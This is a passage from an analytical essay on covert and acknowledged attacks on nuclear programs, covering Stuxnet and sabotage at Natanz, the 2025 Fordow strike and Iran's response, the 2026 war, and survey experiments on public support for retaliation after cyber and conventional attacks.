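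The comparison also leaves out strikes that governments considered but never carried out. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys both these and the strikes that went ahead, and Braut-Hegghammer notes that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program during the Cold War. A government that expects a major war whether or not it admits an attack will often decide not to attack. Osirak and al-Kibar belong to the smaller group of cases in which leaders thought they could manage the response, so they are a poor guide to how a stronger and less distracted rival would respond.

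## Stuxnet and sabotage at Natanz: damage without a message

Unlike Syria's leaders, who knew at once that someone had bombed their reactor, engineers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant spent much of the period from late 2007 to mid-2010 unaware that they were under attack. Malicious software called Stuxnet was interfering with the controls of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Its makers disguised the damage as ordinary breakdowns, so Iran lost equipment without receiving any warning to stop its program.

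### Making sabotage look like bad engineering

Natanz suited this kind of sabotage because its centrifuges already broke often. The standard Iranian model, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design that Iran could never run reliably. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they crashed and by adding a protection system that isolated broken ones while the rest kept running. A broken centrifuge appeared as a gray dot on the control-room screens, and operators had seen gray dots since the plant opened.

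The first known version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, which strained their rotors. It also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators saw nothing unusual. The software tracked the centrifuges' condition and could stop before too many failed at once. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this version could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

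In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method. About once a month, the new version of Stuxnet either ran the centrifuge rotors a third faster than normal for 15 minutes or tried to slow them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Either change could break the rotors, and alternating between them made the cause harder to find.

Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" by design. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so destroying every working machine at once would have delayed the program little more than gradual damage did, and it would have exposed the attack. The attackers also hoped that gradual damage would lead the Iranians to blame bad parts or incompetence. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) quotes a participant who told the New York Times that the failures were meant to "make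 them feel they were stupid." Iran shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired some of its nuclear scientists.

President Bush chose sabotage because he wanted an option between air strikes and doing nothing. President Obama, who continued the operation, told aides that if it failed, Israel might attack Iran before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work. Delaying Iran's nuclear program was therefore valuable even if Iran never learned who had caused the delay.

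### Centrifuges lost and time gained

The usual estimate of about 1,000 damaged centrifuges comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which used IAEA inspection reports. The reports showed 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant. Warrick (2011) reported in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* that IAEA cameras had recorded workers hauling away many crates of broken equipment.

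These records show that centrifuges broke but not why. Albright and his colleagues considered whether Iran had made a bad batch of centrifuges, and could not confirm that Natanz used the electrical equipment that Stuxnet targeted. Iran also enriched uranium faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than in the previous months, though its output was still well below what its machines should have produced.

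Estimates of the delay vary even more. Langner puts it at two years, but acknowledges that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. The Cato Institute, an American research organization, quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay as saying that Stuxnet caused "only a temporary slow-down" in enrichment at best. It adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) considers the evidence of damage inconclusive and suggests that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran overall.

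A growing stockpile does not rule out a delay, since it might have grown faster without Stuxnet. But the production figures are hard to reconcile with a two-year delay.

### Pressure without a warning

A government can give in to a threat only if it knows that someone is hurting it because of its policy and will stop if the policy changes. An Iranian official who blamed poor workmanship for the broken centrifuges had reason to hire better engineers, but not to fear another attack. Stuxnet therefore could not deter Iran while it remained hidden.

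Hidden sabotage may still help persuade a government to abandon a project. Vićić and colleagues model a state that communicates its demand by openly threatening sanctions while secretly sabotaging its rival's program. The sabotage makes the program look less likely to succeed, and therefore less worth pursuing.

Suppose success is worth 100 points to the rival and sanctions would subtract 30, so it should continue only if it thinks its chance of success is above 30 percent. The true chance is 40 percent, but sabotage makes it look like 20. If the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone is sabotaging its program, it will put its chance of success at 24 percent (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40) and give up. If it thinks the chance of sabotage is 80 percent, its estimate rises to 36 percent and it continues.

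A rival that is certain of sabotage will correct for it fully and estimate its chance at 40 percent, so the attacker gains nothing. Yet the attacker cannot easily stop paying for sabotage, because stopping would encourage the rival. The rival would see results that pointed to a 40 percent chance, assume that sabotage was still hiding half its progress, and conclude that the true figure was 80 percent.

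Iran accepted temporary limits on its program in November 2013, more than three years after the discovery of Stuxnet. By then Iranian leaders had a good explanation for the earlier failures, so doubts about their own engineers probably did little to bring about the agreement, unless other, undetected sabotage was still causing such doubts.

### Discovery, attribution and silence

A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Vićić and colleagues repeat the common account that a coding error let it escape from Natanz. Langner thinks this is technically impossible, because the infected controllers did not contain the code that spread it. He argues that contractors carried it to other clients on their laptops, and that the attackers expected this. The later version was much easier to detect than the first, which suggests that the attackers had become more willing to risk discovery,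 though Langner considers it "a stretch" to say they wanted to be discovered.

In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites but that Iran had stopped it from doing harm. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges." What had first looked like an accident was now known to be an attack, though the attacker was unknown. On 1 June 2012 the New York Times reporter David Sanger described the operation in detail, drawing on American officials who, in Langner's view, seemed eager to take credit. The operation remains nominally covert because neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged it.

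Iran learned from Stuxnet's discovery that its enemies could reach a plant with no internet connection. It already knew from years of diplomacy that Washington wanted it to stop enriching uranium, but it could not tell which step would bring more sabotage or whether concessions would end it. The attackers could not have offered to call off Stuxnet in return for a concession because, as Langner points out, they had no way to disable it on controllers it had already infected. Iran also blocked their communications with the software in August 2010.

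### The trouble with showing a cyber weapon

A state can test a missile in public and still use the design afterward. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) explains that revealing a cyber capability can make a threat less credible, because the target can repair the weakness or change its systems. Once Iran knew what to look for, it could have found infected engineering computers by searching for a single file name. A target has little reason to believe an attacker that only claims it can damage a plant, but an attacker that describes its method as proof may lose the ability to carry out the threat.

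Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, argue that sabotage works better for degrading an opponent's performance and making room for other policies than for coercion. An operation small enough to remain deniable usually cannot do enough harm to make a determined government change course. Lindsay reached a related conclusion in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), finding that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is intact, because they suit states that want to hurt a rival but fear open war. That fear limits the conflict whether or not the cyberattack sends a message.

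Secrecy may not be the only reason cyber threats are weak. Booth and Reddie ran a wargame with 1,090 players in which each player chose an action, heard the other players' threats and could then change course. Cyber threats changed players' minds less often than nuclear threats. Booth and Reddie infer that players believed the cyber threats but took the likely harm less seriously. If real leaders think the same way, a government's cyber threats would still be fairly weak even if it found a safe way to demonstrate its cyber weapons.

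Some researchers see more signaling value in sabotage. Rovner and colleagues note that saboteurs sometimes want the target to discover them, because discovery proves that they can get past its security. Langner thinks some of the attackers may have recognized that exposing Stuxnet would show the world what a superpower could do, since a government "cannot display USB sticks at a military parade." He also notes that Stuxnet took control of the plant's machinery by misusing industrial controllers' legitimate features, which manufacturers cannot quickly remove. The attackers lost their access to Natanz when Stuxnet was exposed, but Iran still had to worry about similar attacks elsewhere.

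Lindsay later placed more weight on communication. The Hertie School's summary of one of his talks describes Stuxnet as part of twenty years of mixed covert action and diplomacy, in which adversaries sometimes colluded and secrecy had stabilizing effects. This resembles Carson's account of the air war over Korea, but Washington knew about the Soviet pilots while they were flying, whereas Iran could not have colluded over Stuxnet until it knew the worm existed.

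A general reputation for sabotage may make a rival more afraid to start a program. But in the model by Vićić and colleagues, a rival that expects sabotage and starts anyway will be quicker to blame its failures on foreign agents and keep going.

### The explosions of 2020 and 2021

Later attacks on Natanz were soon recognizable as sabotage rather than bad workmanship. In July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked a building where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iranian officials called it sabotage, and in September Salehi announced that Iran would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. The attack destroyed valuable equipment but also gave Iran a reason to build its next workshop where bombs would have trouble reaching it.

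On 11 April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* explains that centrifuges have to slow down gradually, so losing both main and backup power could shake many of them apart. Rovner and colleagues attribute the attack to Israel. Because it used explosives instead of software at the plant Stuxnet had attacked, they see it as a sign that older methods remain better for causing heavy damage.

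Iran publicly blamed Israel, which did not claim responsibility. Unlike Assad in 2007, Iranian leaders could hardly pretend that nothing important had happened, because Natanz was a well-known plant under international inspection. They now knew they had been attacked and believed they knew by whom, but the explosion still came without a stated demand or limit. Iran and the United States were then holding indirect talks about reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement. Tehran could take the attack as a warning to stop enriching uranium or as an attempt to ruin the talks, and those interpretations called for opposite responses.

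### Did the sabotage lead to 60 percent enrichment?

Two days after the April explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, according to AFP's *Iran tells UN agency it will start enriching uranium to 60%* (2021). It had previously reached 20 percent, and weapons generally require about 90. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) dates Iran's formal notice to 13 April. On 14 April the IAEA found preparations almost complete, and on 17 April its inspectors verified that production had begun.

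Reuters' *Iran cuts number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 60% purity* (2021) described Iran's decision to enrich to 60% as a response to the explosion. Iranian statements partly support this. Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, quotes a senior diplomat who promised to replace the damaged centrifuges and add 1,000 more powerful ones. But Iran's envoy to the IAEA gave a different reason, saying the higher enrichment would improve the country's medical isotopes.

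Iran had also been moving in this direction before the attack. It resumed enrichment to 20 percent in January 2021, and in February its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said it might go to 60 percent if the country needed to. Higher enrichment gave Iranian negotiators something to trade away in the talks. Iran had first enriched to 20 percent in February 2010, months before anyone discovered Stuxnet, so it did not need a visible attack to take such a step.

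The explosion probably determined when Iran moved to 60 percent, and may have persuaded leaders who were still hesitating. The two-day gap is strong evidence about timing, but it is much harder to show that Iran would have stayed at 20 percent without the sabotage, because it might have made the same move if the talks had later stalled.

Iran could also still respond in this way after the attack. According to The National's *Iran has enriched uranium to 63% purity, IAEA says*, the damage appears to have reduced output at the large underground plant. Iran produced the 60 percent uranium at a smaller pilot plant above ground, where by 22 April it was using only one group of centrifuges. The sabotage had limited how much uranium Iran could enrich, and Iran responded by enriching a small amount much further. Israel's silence did not prevent this, though it may have made it easier for Iran to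 respond through its nuclear program instead of attacking Israel openly.

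## The strike on Fordow: open force with a stated limit

Iran went on enriching uranium to 60 percent after the 2021 explosion at Natanz, and the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of this material by June 2025. That month the United States bombed the plants that produced it. President Trump announced the strikes within an hour of the last bombs, and his officials told Iran that they did not intend to overthrow its government. Trump also warned that Iran would face much heavier attacks if it retaliated or refused to make peace.

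### An American strike inside Israel's war

Israel started the war on 13 June with a surprise bombardment of Iran's military and nuclear sites. Iranian officials warned the United States to stay out or face dire consequences across the region, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Iran strikes US base in Qatar; Trump says Israel-Iran ceasefire coming*. Israel damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz but could not destroy the one at Fordow, which Iran had built deep inside a mountain. The conventional bomb most likely to reach the Fordow plant was a 30,000-pound American weapon that only American B-2 bombers could deliver.

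On 19 June Trump's spokeswoman said he would decide within two weeks whether to attack. Two days later, seven B-2s flew east to Iran while others flew west over the Pacific as decoys. The bombers dropped 12 of the large bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Trump kept the operation secret until it was over, then acknowledged it at once.

### The limit and the threat

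In a televised address that night, Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. He warned that future attacks would be "far greater and a lot easier" if Iran did not make peace. On social media, he threatened to answer any retaliation with much more force than the US had just used.

The next morning his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the mission "was not and has not been about regime change." Vice President JD Vance said the United States was at war with Iran's nuclear program and not with Iran. American officials reportedly told Iran the same thing through diplomatic channels and added that the United States planned no further strikes.

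After Osirak, Begin threatened a second strike without stating any limit. Trump's government paired its threat with a limit that Iran could easily recognize, because the United States had attacked only nuclear sites, on a single night. It also announced the strike publicly and reassured Iran's leaders in private, whereas earlier attackers had tended to do one or the other.

Trump blurred this limit himself. On 17 June he had demanded Iran's "unconditional surrender" and written that the United States would not kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, "at least not for now." A few hours after Hegseth and Vance gave their assurances, he asked on social media why there wouldn't be a regime change if Iran's rulers could not make the country great again. He never said what making peace required, so Iran could not tell whether it would have to stop fighting Israel, return to talks or give up enrichment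 for good. Israel was still bombing Iran and had promised no such limit.

### Iran's answer at Al Udeid

On 23 June Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said it had fired 14, one for each bomb the Americans had dropped, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*. Like Schelling's "no gas" rule, a matching number needs no explanation, and it suggests that the exchange is over. The count made the two attacks look more equal than they were, because each American bomb was far heavier than an Iranian warhead. It may also have been wrong, since a Qatari officer quoted in The National's *Iran warned US before attack on American base in Qatar, Trump says* (2025) counted 19 missiles in two waves.

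Iran had warned Qatar before the attack, and the warning reached Washington. The base had already been evacuated, and nobody was hurt. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organization, concluded that Iranian leaders had designed the attack to restore deterrence while preventing further escalation. An analyst interviewed by Doha News gave a simpler reason for the warning, which was Iran's close relationship with Qatar, whose soldiers shared the base. Qatar still condemned the attack as a flagrant violation of its sovereignty.

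Each government then described the attack in the way that suited it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards called it "devastating and powerful." CBS News' *Trump says Iran gave "early notice" about counterstrikes* reported that Trump called it "very weak" and thanked Iran for its "early notice." In a post quoted in Al-Monitor's *Trump announces Iran-Israel ceasefire as IRGC targets Qatar's Al-Udeid* (2025), he wrote that American forces had shot down 13 missiles and let one go because it was no threat. Satellite photographs later showed that a missile had hit a dome housing communications equipment at the base.

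Iran's leaders could tell their public that they had struck back at the United States, while Trump could tell Americans that Iran's attack had done nothing that required a response. He could not hide the attack, as Truman had hidden the role of Soviet pilots in the Korean War, but he could play it down. Acknowledging force makes it clear who attacked, but governments can still disagree publicly about how much the attack mattered.

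Trump had threatened to meet any retaliation with greater force, but he did not do so when Iran retaliated. In Fearon's model, backing down should have lost him public support. As in the crises Snyder and Borghard studied, however, there was little sign that the public held it against him. The threat therefore did not commit him to a second strike.

Hours after the attack, Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the envoy Steve Witkoff had been communicating with the Iranians directly and indirectly. The White House credited Qatar with helping to broker the deal and said the American bombing had helped persuade Israel to accept it. MPR News (2025) described Israeli strikes on several Iranian cities around the time of the announcement, and the next day Trump publicly told Israel to call back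 its aircraft. He had to restrain Israel as well as Iran to keep the conflict within the American limit.

### How much damage the bombs did

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said all three sites had suffered "extremely severe damage and destruction." The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's program by only a few months. In July the Pentagon put the delay at up to two years. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and later admitted it was serious. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the sites had suffered "enormous damage," but he thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

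These assessments measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bombing can destroy centrifuges and still leave Iran with its scientists, spare parts and any uranium it had moved elsewhere. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. But Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, and nobody can estimate the delay to a possible nuclear weapon with much confidence until they know where that uranium is.

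Calling the program "obliterated" also helped Trump diplomatically. If the program was gone, the United States had no reason to attack again, and he could accept a ceasefire without seeming to leave the job unfinished. The leaked assessment undercut that argument, and Trump rejected it angrily. An attacker that limits itself to one night of bombing may need to exaggerate the results to stop there.

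### Inspections and Iran's declared policy

In early July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's inspectors left the country. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would work after the attacks. Grossi told the IAEA's board that Iran then gave inspectors access to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran (quoted in Ahmadova, *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material*, 2025). Iran did not let them into the bombed sites. By November nobody had checked Iran's enriched uranium for five months, and Grossi said verification was "long overdue" (Iran International, *IAEA urges Iran to restore full access to nuclear sites*, 2025).

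In Najafi (2025), *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Iran's envoy to the IAEA blamed the attacks for the situation. After the board passed a resolution demanding more cooperation, Araghchi declared the Cairo agreement void. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while it faced threats and attacks.

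Iran's declared nuclear policy changed less than its treatment of inspectors. Iran stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, denied that it wanted a bomb and insisted on its right to enrich uranium. Araghchi said in November 2025 that Iran was not enriching anywhere because its plants had been attacked. The IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a weapon, but it could no longer confirm what Iran told it.

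The loss of inspections made another attack more likely even if Iran did nothing else. Suppose a government would bomb if it thought the chance of secret weapons work was above 20 percent, and it puts the chance at 30 percent. If inspectors would detect such work nine times out of ten and they find nothing, the estimate falls to about 4 percent and the government holds off. If no inspectors can visit, the estimate stays at 30 percent and the government bombs. Iran may have kept its sites closed to preserve some bargaining power or to hide what had survived so that it would not be attacked again, but this meant giving up its best means of showing that it was not building a weapon.

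### The return to war in 2026

The ceasefire lasted eight months. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of antigovernment protesters, and the United States began its largest military buildup in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu urged Trump to join an attack on Iran's leadership. In February Trump said Iran had restarted its nuclear program and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. The first claim contradicted his earlier statement that the program had been obliterated, and American intelligence agencies thought such missiles were many years away.

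American and Israeli forces launched hundreds of strikes on 28 February, while the United States and Iran were still negotiating. The first attacks killed Khamenei and other senior officials, who had kept meeting in person because the attackers had led them to think no strike was imminent. That day Trump said the purpose was regime change, which Hegseth and Vance had ruled out in June 2025.

Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. It attacked Al Udeid again in early March. It also targeted commercial data centers in the Gulf.

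The attackers also returned to nuclear sites. They struck Natanz in the first days of the war, and the United States hit it again with bunker-busting bombs on 21 March. Iran responded by firing at Dimona, a town near Israel's nuclear research center, and injured at least 78 people. On 27 March Israel bombed a heavy-water complex near Arak and a uranium-processing plant at Ardakan. The danger spread to countries that had no part in Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at the United Arab Emirates' Barakah nuclear power plant, which then needed diesel generators for backup power.

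| | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American aims | Destroy enrichment plants, without regime change | Regime change and preventing a nuclear weapon; later, a nuclear deal and reopening the Strait of Hormuz |
| American targets | Three nuclear sites in one night | Leaders, military forces, infrastructure and nuclear sites |
| Iran's response to the United States | One salvo at one base, with advance warning | Repeated attacks on bases, Gulf states and shipping |
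| Outcome | Ceasefire announced two days after the American strikes | No settlement by early December 2026 |

A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum of understanding in June. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions but not permanently end them. The two sides disagreed about inspections almost at once. According to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), Grossi indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked three commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The United States bombed 80 targets, including the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, and restored its naval blockade of Iranian ports.

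Fighting has continued since then, though less intensely than in March. On 1 December 2026 Trump said of a deal with Iran, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer," as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Iranian officials said the same day that they had plans to break the blockade. On 5 December PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described a war with no end in sight.

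The nuclear dispute is also unresolved. In the quarter before the IAEA's November meeting, its inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to inspect it the next day, when Israel began bombing. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has said that Iran will not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

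### Did the limit work?

On one reading, the limit worked in June 2025 and failed later for unrelated reasons. The best evidence is that Iran fired one salvo in 2025 but fought a regional war in 2026. Acknowledgment alone cannot explain the difference, because the United States acknowledged its attacks both times. Iran's leaders could safely stop after firing on Al Udeid in 2025, because the Americans had said they wanted only to destroy the enrichment plants. In 2026 Iran's surviving leaders had much less to lose by fighting on, since the attackers had killed their colleagues and announced that they wanted to remove the government.

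Iran also did not break the ceasefire with another attack on American forces. The United States and Israel started the second war for reasons that had little to do with the strike on Fordow, including the killing of protesters and the chance to strike Iran's leaders together.

But Iran may have had other reasons for restraint in 2025. Israel had spent ten days destroying Iran's missile launchers and air defenses and killing its commanders. Even without assurances from Washington, Iran might have chosen a symbolic response to avoid fighting the United States and Israel at once. The 2026 attack was also much larger, which could explain Iran's larger response regardless of what Trump said about his aims.

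The second reading is that the strike brought a pause but made the dispute more dangerous. It left Iran with uranium that inspectors could not find and a new reason to keep them out. In November 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reported that Najafi had again argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. Iran had obstructed inspectors before June 2025, but they could still measure its declared stock of enriched uranium.

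Iran's restraint may also have increased the risk of escalation. Its leaders presumably meant the warning and the matching number of missiles to show that they did not want a larger war. Trump called it a "very weak response, which we expected," and an American official who believed that would have expected a second attack to carry little risk. No public record shows that this belief led to the decision in February 2026, but any government that retaliates gently so that its opponent can stop risks appearing weak.

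The nuclear evidence only partly supports this second reading. The attackers began the 2026 war by killing Iran's leaders, and they tried to bring down its government. If missing uranium had been the main cause of the war, they would have had reason to concentrate on finding or burying it. Still, uncertainty about the nuclear program gave Trump a public argument for war, which would have been harder to make if inspectors had been counting Iran's uranium every few weeks.

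The first reading better explains the two days after the strike, and the second better explains why the pause did not become a settlement. Washington told Iran what it would not do that week, but not how much enrichment it would tolerate, what inspections it required or how long the assurance would last. Negotiators did not settle those questions in the eight months they had.

Nothing made the assurance hard to abandon, either. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026, and polls showed that the economy and the war were among the main reasons, but voters were reacting to the war itself and its effect on prices. There is little sign that they were punishing him for breaking his officials' June 2025 promise about regime change. A leader who wants a rival to rely on a stated limit for more than a few days would need to give something harder to take back, such as a signed agreement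 or a commitment shared with allies who would object if it were broken. After February 2026, Iran's leaders have good reason to discount another verbal assurance from Washington.

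## Experiments on attack type and certainty of attribution

The sabotage at Natanz in 2021 and the American strike on Fordow in 2025 differed in weapon, damage and publicity, and Iran was much weaker the second time, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one factor. Several researchers have used hypothetical attacks, changing one factor at a time, to test how each affects people's desire to retaliate. If admitting an attack puts the target's leaders under public pressure, the strength of that pressure depends on these effects.

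### How a vignette experiment works

In a *vignette experiment*, each participant reads or watches a short account of a made-up event and then says what the government should do. Researchers randomly assign each participant one of several versions. Suppose 200 people read that a missile attack killed thousands of their fellow citizens, and another 200 read that a cyberattack did. If 55 percent of the first group and 42 percent of the second want retaliatory airstrikes, the type of weapon is probably the reason. Random assignment makes the groups similar in age, politics and temperament, and chance alone would produce a gap of 10 points or more only about one time in twenty.

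The gap between the two percentages is more informative than either one. Respondents risk nothing by demanding airstrikes in a survey, so both percentages may be very different in a real crisis. The gap may also be smaller outside the survey because, as in the experiments on audience costs, each detail stands out more in a short text than in news coverage.

### The weapon

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described an experiment on attack type for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked almost 1,100 Americans to read about a cyberattack, a conventional air attack or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure, and they also varied the damage. In the scenarios where thousands died, 42 percent supported responding with airstrikes to a cyberattack, 55 percent to a conventional attack and 62 percent to a nuclear attack.

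If only the damage mattered, these figures would be about the same. In a 2019 article, Kreps and Schneider called such barriers between types of weapon "firebreaks." They suggested that people may react less strongly to cyberattacks because they cannot picture one that kills thousands, and because deaths from a failed water supply would come days later, without any bombs to see. They also suggested that it is harder to identify who launched a cyberattack. That reason has more to do with secrecy than with the weapon, and this experiment could not separate the effects of the two.

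Americans also reacted mildly to a real intrusion. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had used flaws in SolarWinds software to steal information from American agencies and businesses. According to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 42 percent of 2,500 Americans polled soon afterward chose an offensive response, cyber or physical, as their first preference. More than two-thirds preferred one when asked about a hypothetical case in which Russian-sponsored attackers stole personal data in person. The comparison is rough because only the SolarWinds theft was real. Only 48 percent of those polled had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it.

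### Deaths and money

*Hitting Back or Holding Back in Cyberspace* (2023), by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, varied several features of a cyberattack at once, including the harm, the attacker and the target. According to The World, Americans chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, and they treated billions of dollars in economic damage much like several deaths. The attacker's motive and the kind of target, such as a business, a hospital or the military, mattered less. People generally wanted to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but support for going further rose gradually with the damage, and Leal and Musgrave found "no bright line" between severe and milder attacks.

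If public anger grows gradually with the damage done, an attacker has no clearly safe threshold to stay below, and one who causes more harm than planned will face somewhat more pressure for retaliation.

*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) varied both the weapon and the damage in its main experiment, which had 1,848 participants in the United States, Britain and Israel. Four groups watched realistic television reports of unidentified terrorists attacking a railway. The attackers used either cyber or conventional means, and either derailed a train, killing seven people, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Participants rated their support for cyber and missile strikes against the attacker on a scale from 1 to 6.

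| Average support for strikes | Seven killed | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional attack | 3.42 | 3.23 |
| Cyberattack | 3.26 | 3.02 |

The researchers conclude that a cyberattack provokes as much demand for retaliation as a conventional one if it kills people, and less if it does not. This is stronger than their results justify. After they adjusted for participants' backgrounds, support for retaliation was about 0.15 points lower for the deadly cyberattack than for the deadly conventional one. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but that does not prove there was none. Across all four reports, support was about 0.19 points lower when the attack was cyber and about 0.21 points lower when it killed nobody, so the weapon and the damage mattered about equally.

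Both effects were small compared with differences between countries. Israelis who saw the mildest attack, the cyber theft, averaged 3.64, while Britons who saw the deadly conventional attack averaged 2.80. Among Americans, none of the reports made a clear difference.

A fifth group watched no report but wanted about as much retaliation as those who had watched reports of deadly attacks. They were asked how to respond to an attack they knew nothing about, and they seem to have imagined a terrible one. A follow-up survey of 737 people supported this explanation. A government that announces an attack but keeps the details secret might have the same effect on its public.

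Shandler and colleagues also measured emotions, and found that anger explained part of the support for strikes better than anxiety or a sense of threat did. They could not assign anger at random, so this finding is less secure than the comparison between reports. But it suggests that the public may want revenge before anyone knows who was responsible. The researchers cite earlier work showing that angry people will support punishing groups that resemble the attacker. An attacker that keeps quiet could therefore direct some of the anger toward an uninvolved country.

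### Certainty and timing

Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin, who later ran the experiment with West Point cadets, proposed a different explanation in *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023). They varied the weapon, the damage, how certain the government was about the attacker, and when it reached that conclusion. They treated certainty and timing as two parts of an attack's covertness. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and covertness affected it more than the weapon or the damage did.

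If retaliation is delayed, anger may fade and the retaliation may look less like a response. The Russian operation against SolarWinds had been running since March 2020, nine months before its discovery. The National Interest warns that such a late response may do more to escalate a conflict than to deter another attack.

*Cyberattacks and Public Opinion*, a study of 2,025 Americans, proposes that people need some minimum level of certainty before they will support economic, diplomatic or military retaliation. Lower certainty generally reduced support for retaliation, but how much depended on the suspect and on the participant's political party. People gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than they did rivals. When the evidence was ambiguous, they relied on their existing views of the suspected country. Ryan Shandler, one of the researchers, said that people "use mental shortcuts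 to make decisions" (Georgia Tech, *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, 2024).

Suppose most voters would support retaliating against an ally only if their government were 90 percent certain the ally was responsible, but would support retaliating against a rival at 60 percent. An attack that investigators could trace with 70 percent certainty would be fairly safe for the ally and dangerous for the rival. States that sabotage each other's strategic programs are usually rivals, so they should expect uncertainty to protect them less than the average result suggests.

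### Cadets and officials

The people who advise on a response to an attack may think differently from voters, who do not choose it. Sukin and Hedgecock gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy an account of an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either cyber or armed, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. Each cadet chose one response from a list that ran from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

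After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 percent after an armed attack. Much of this gap comes from how the researchers defined escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it moved from cyber to armed force or from insurgents to the state behind them. A cadet who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not escalate, because bombing Iran counted as a proportional response.

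The researchers addressed this problem by comparing the cadets' choices with random ones. When Iranian-sponsored insurgents launched a cyberattack, 54 percent of cadets escalated, compared with 43 percent expected from random choices. When the same insurgents used armed force, 9 percent escalated, compared with an expected 29 percent. The cadets' preferences were therefore real, but the headline figures overstate the difference between cyber and armed attacks.

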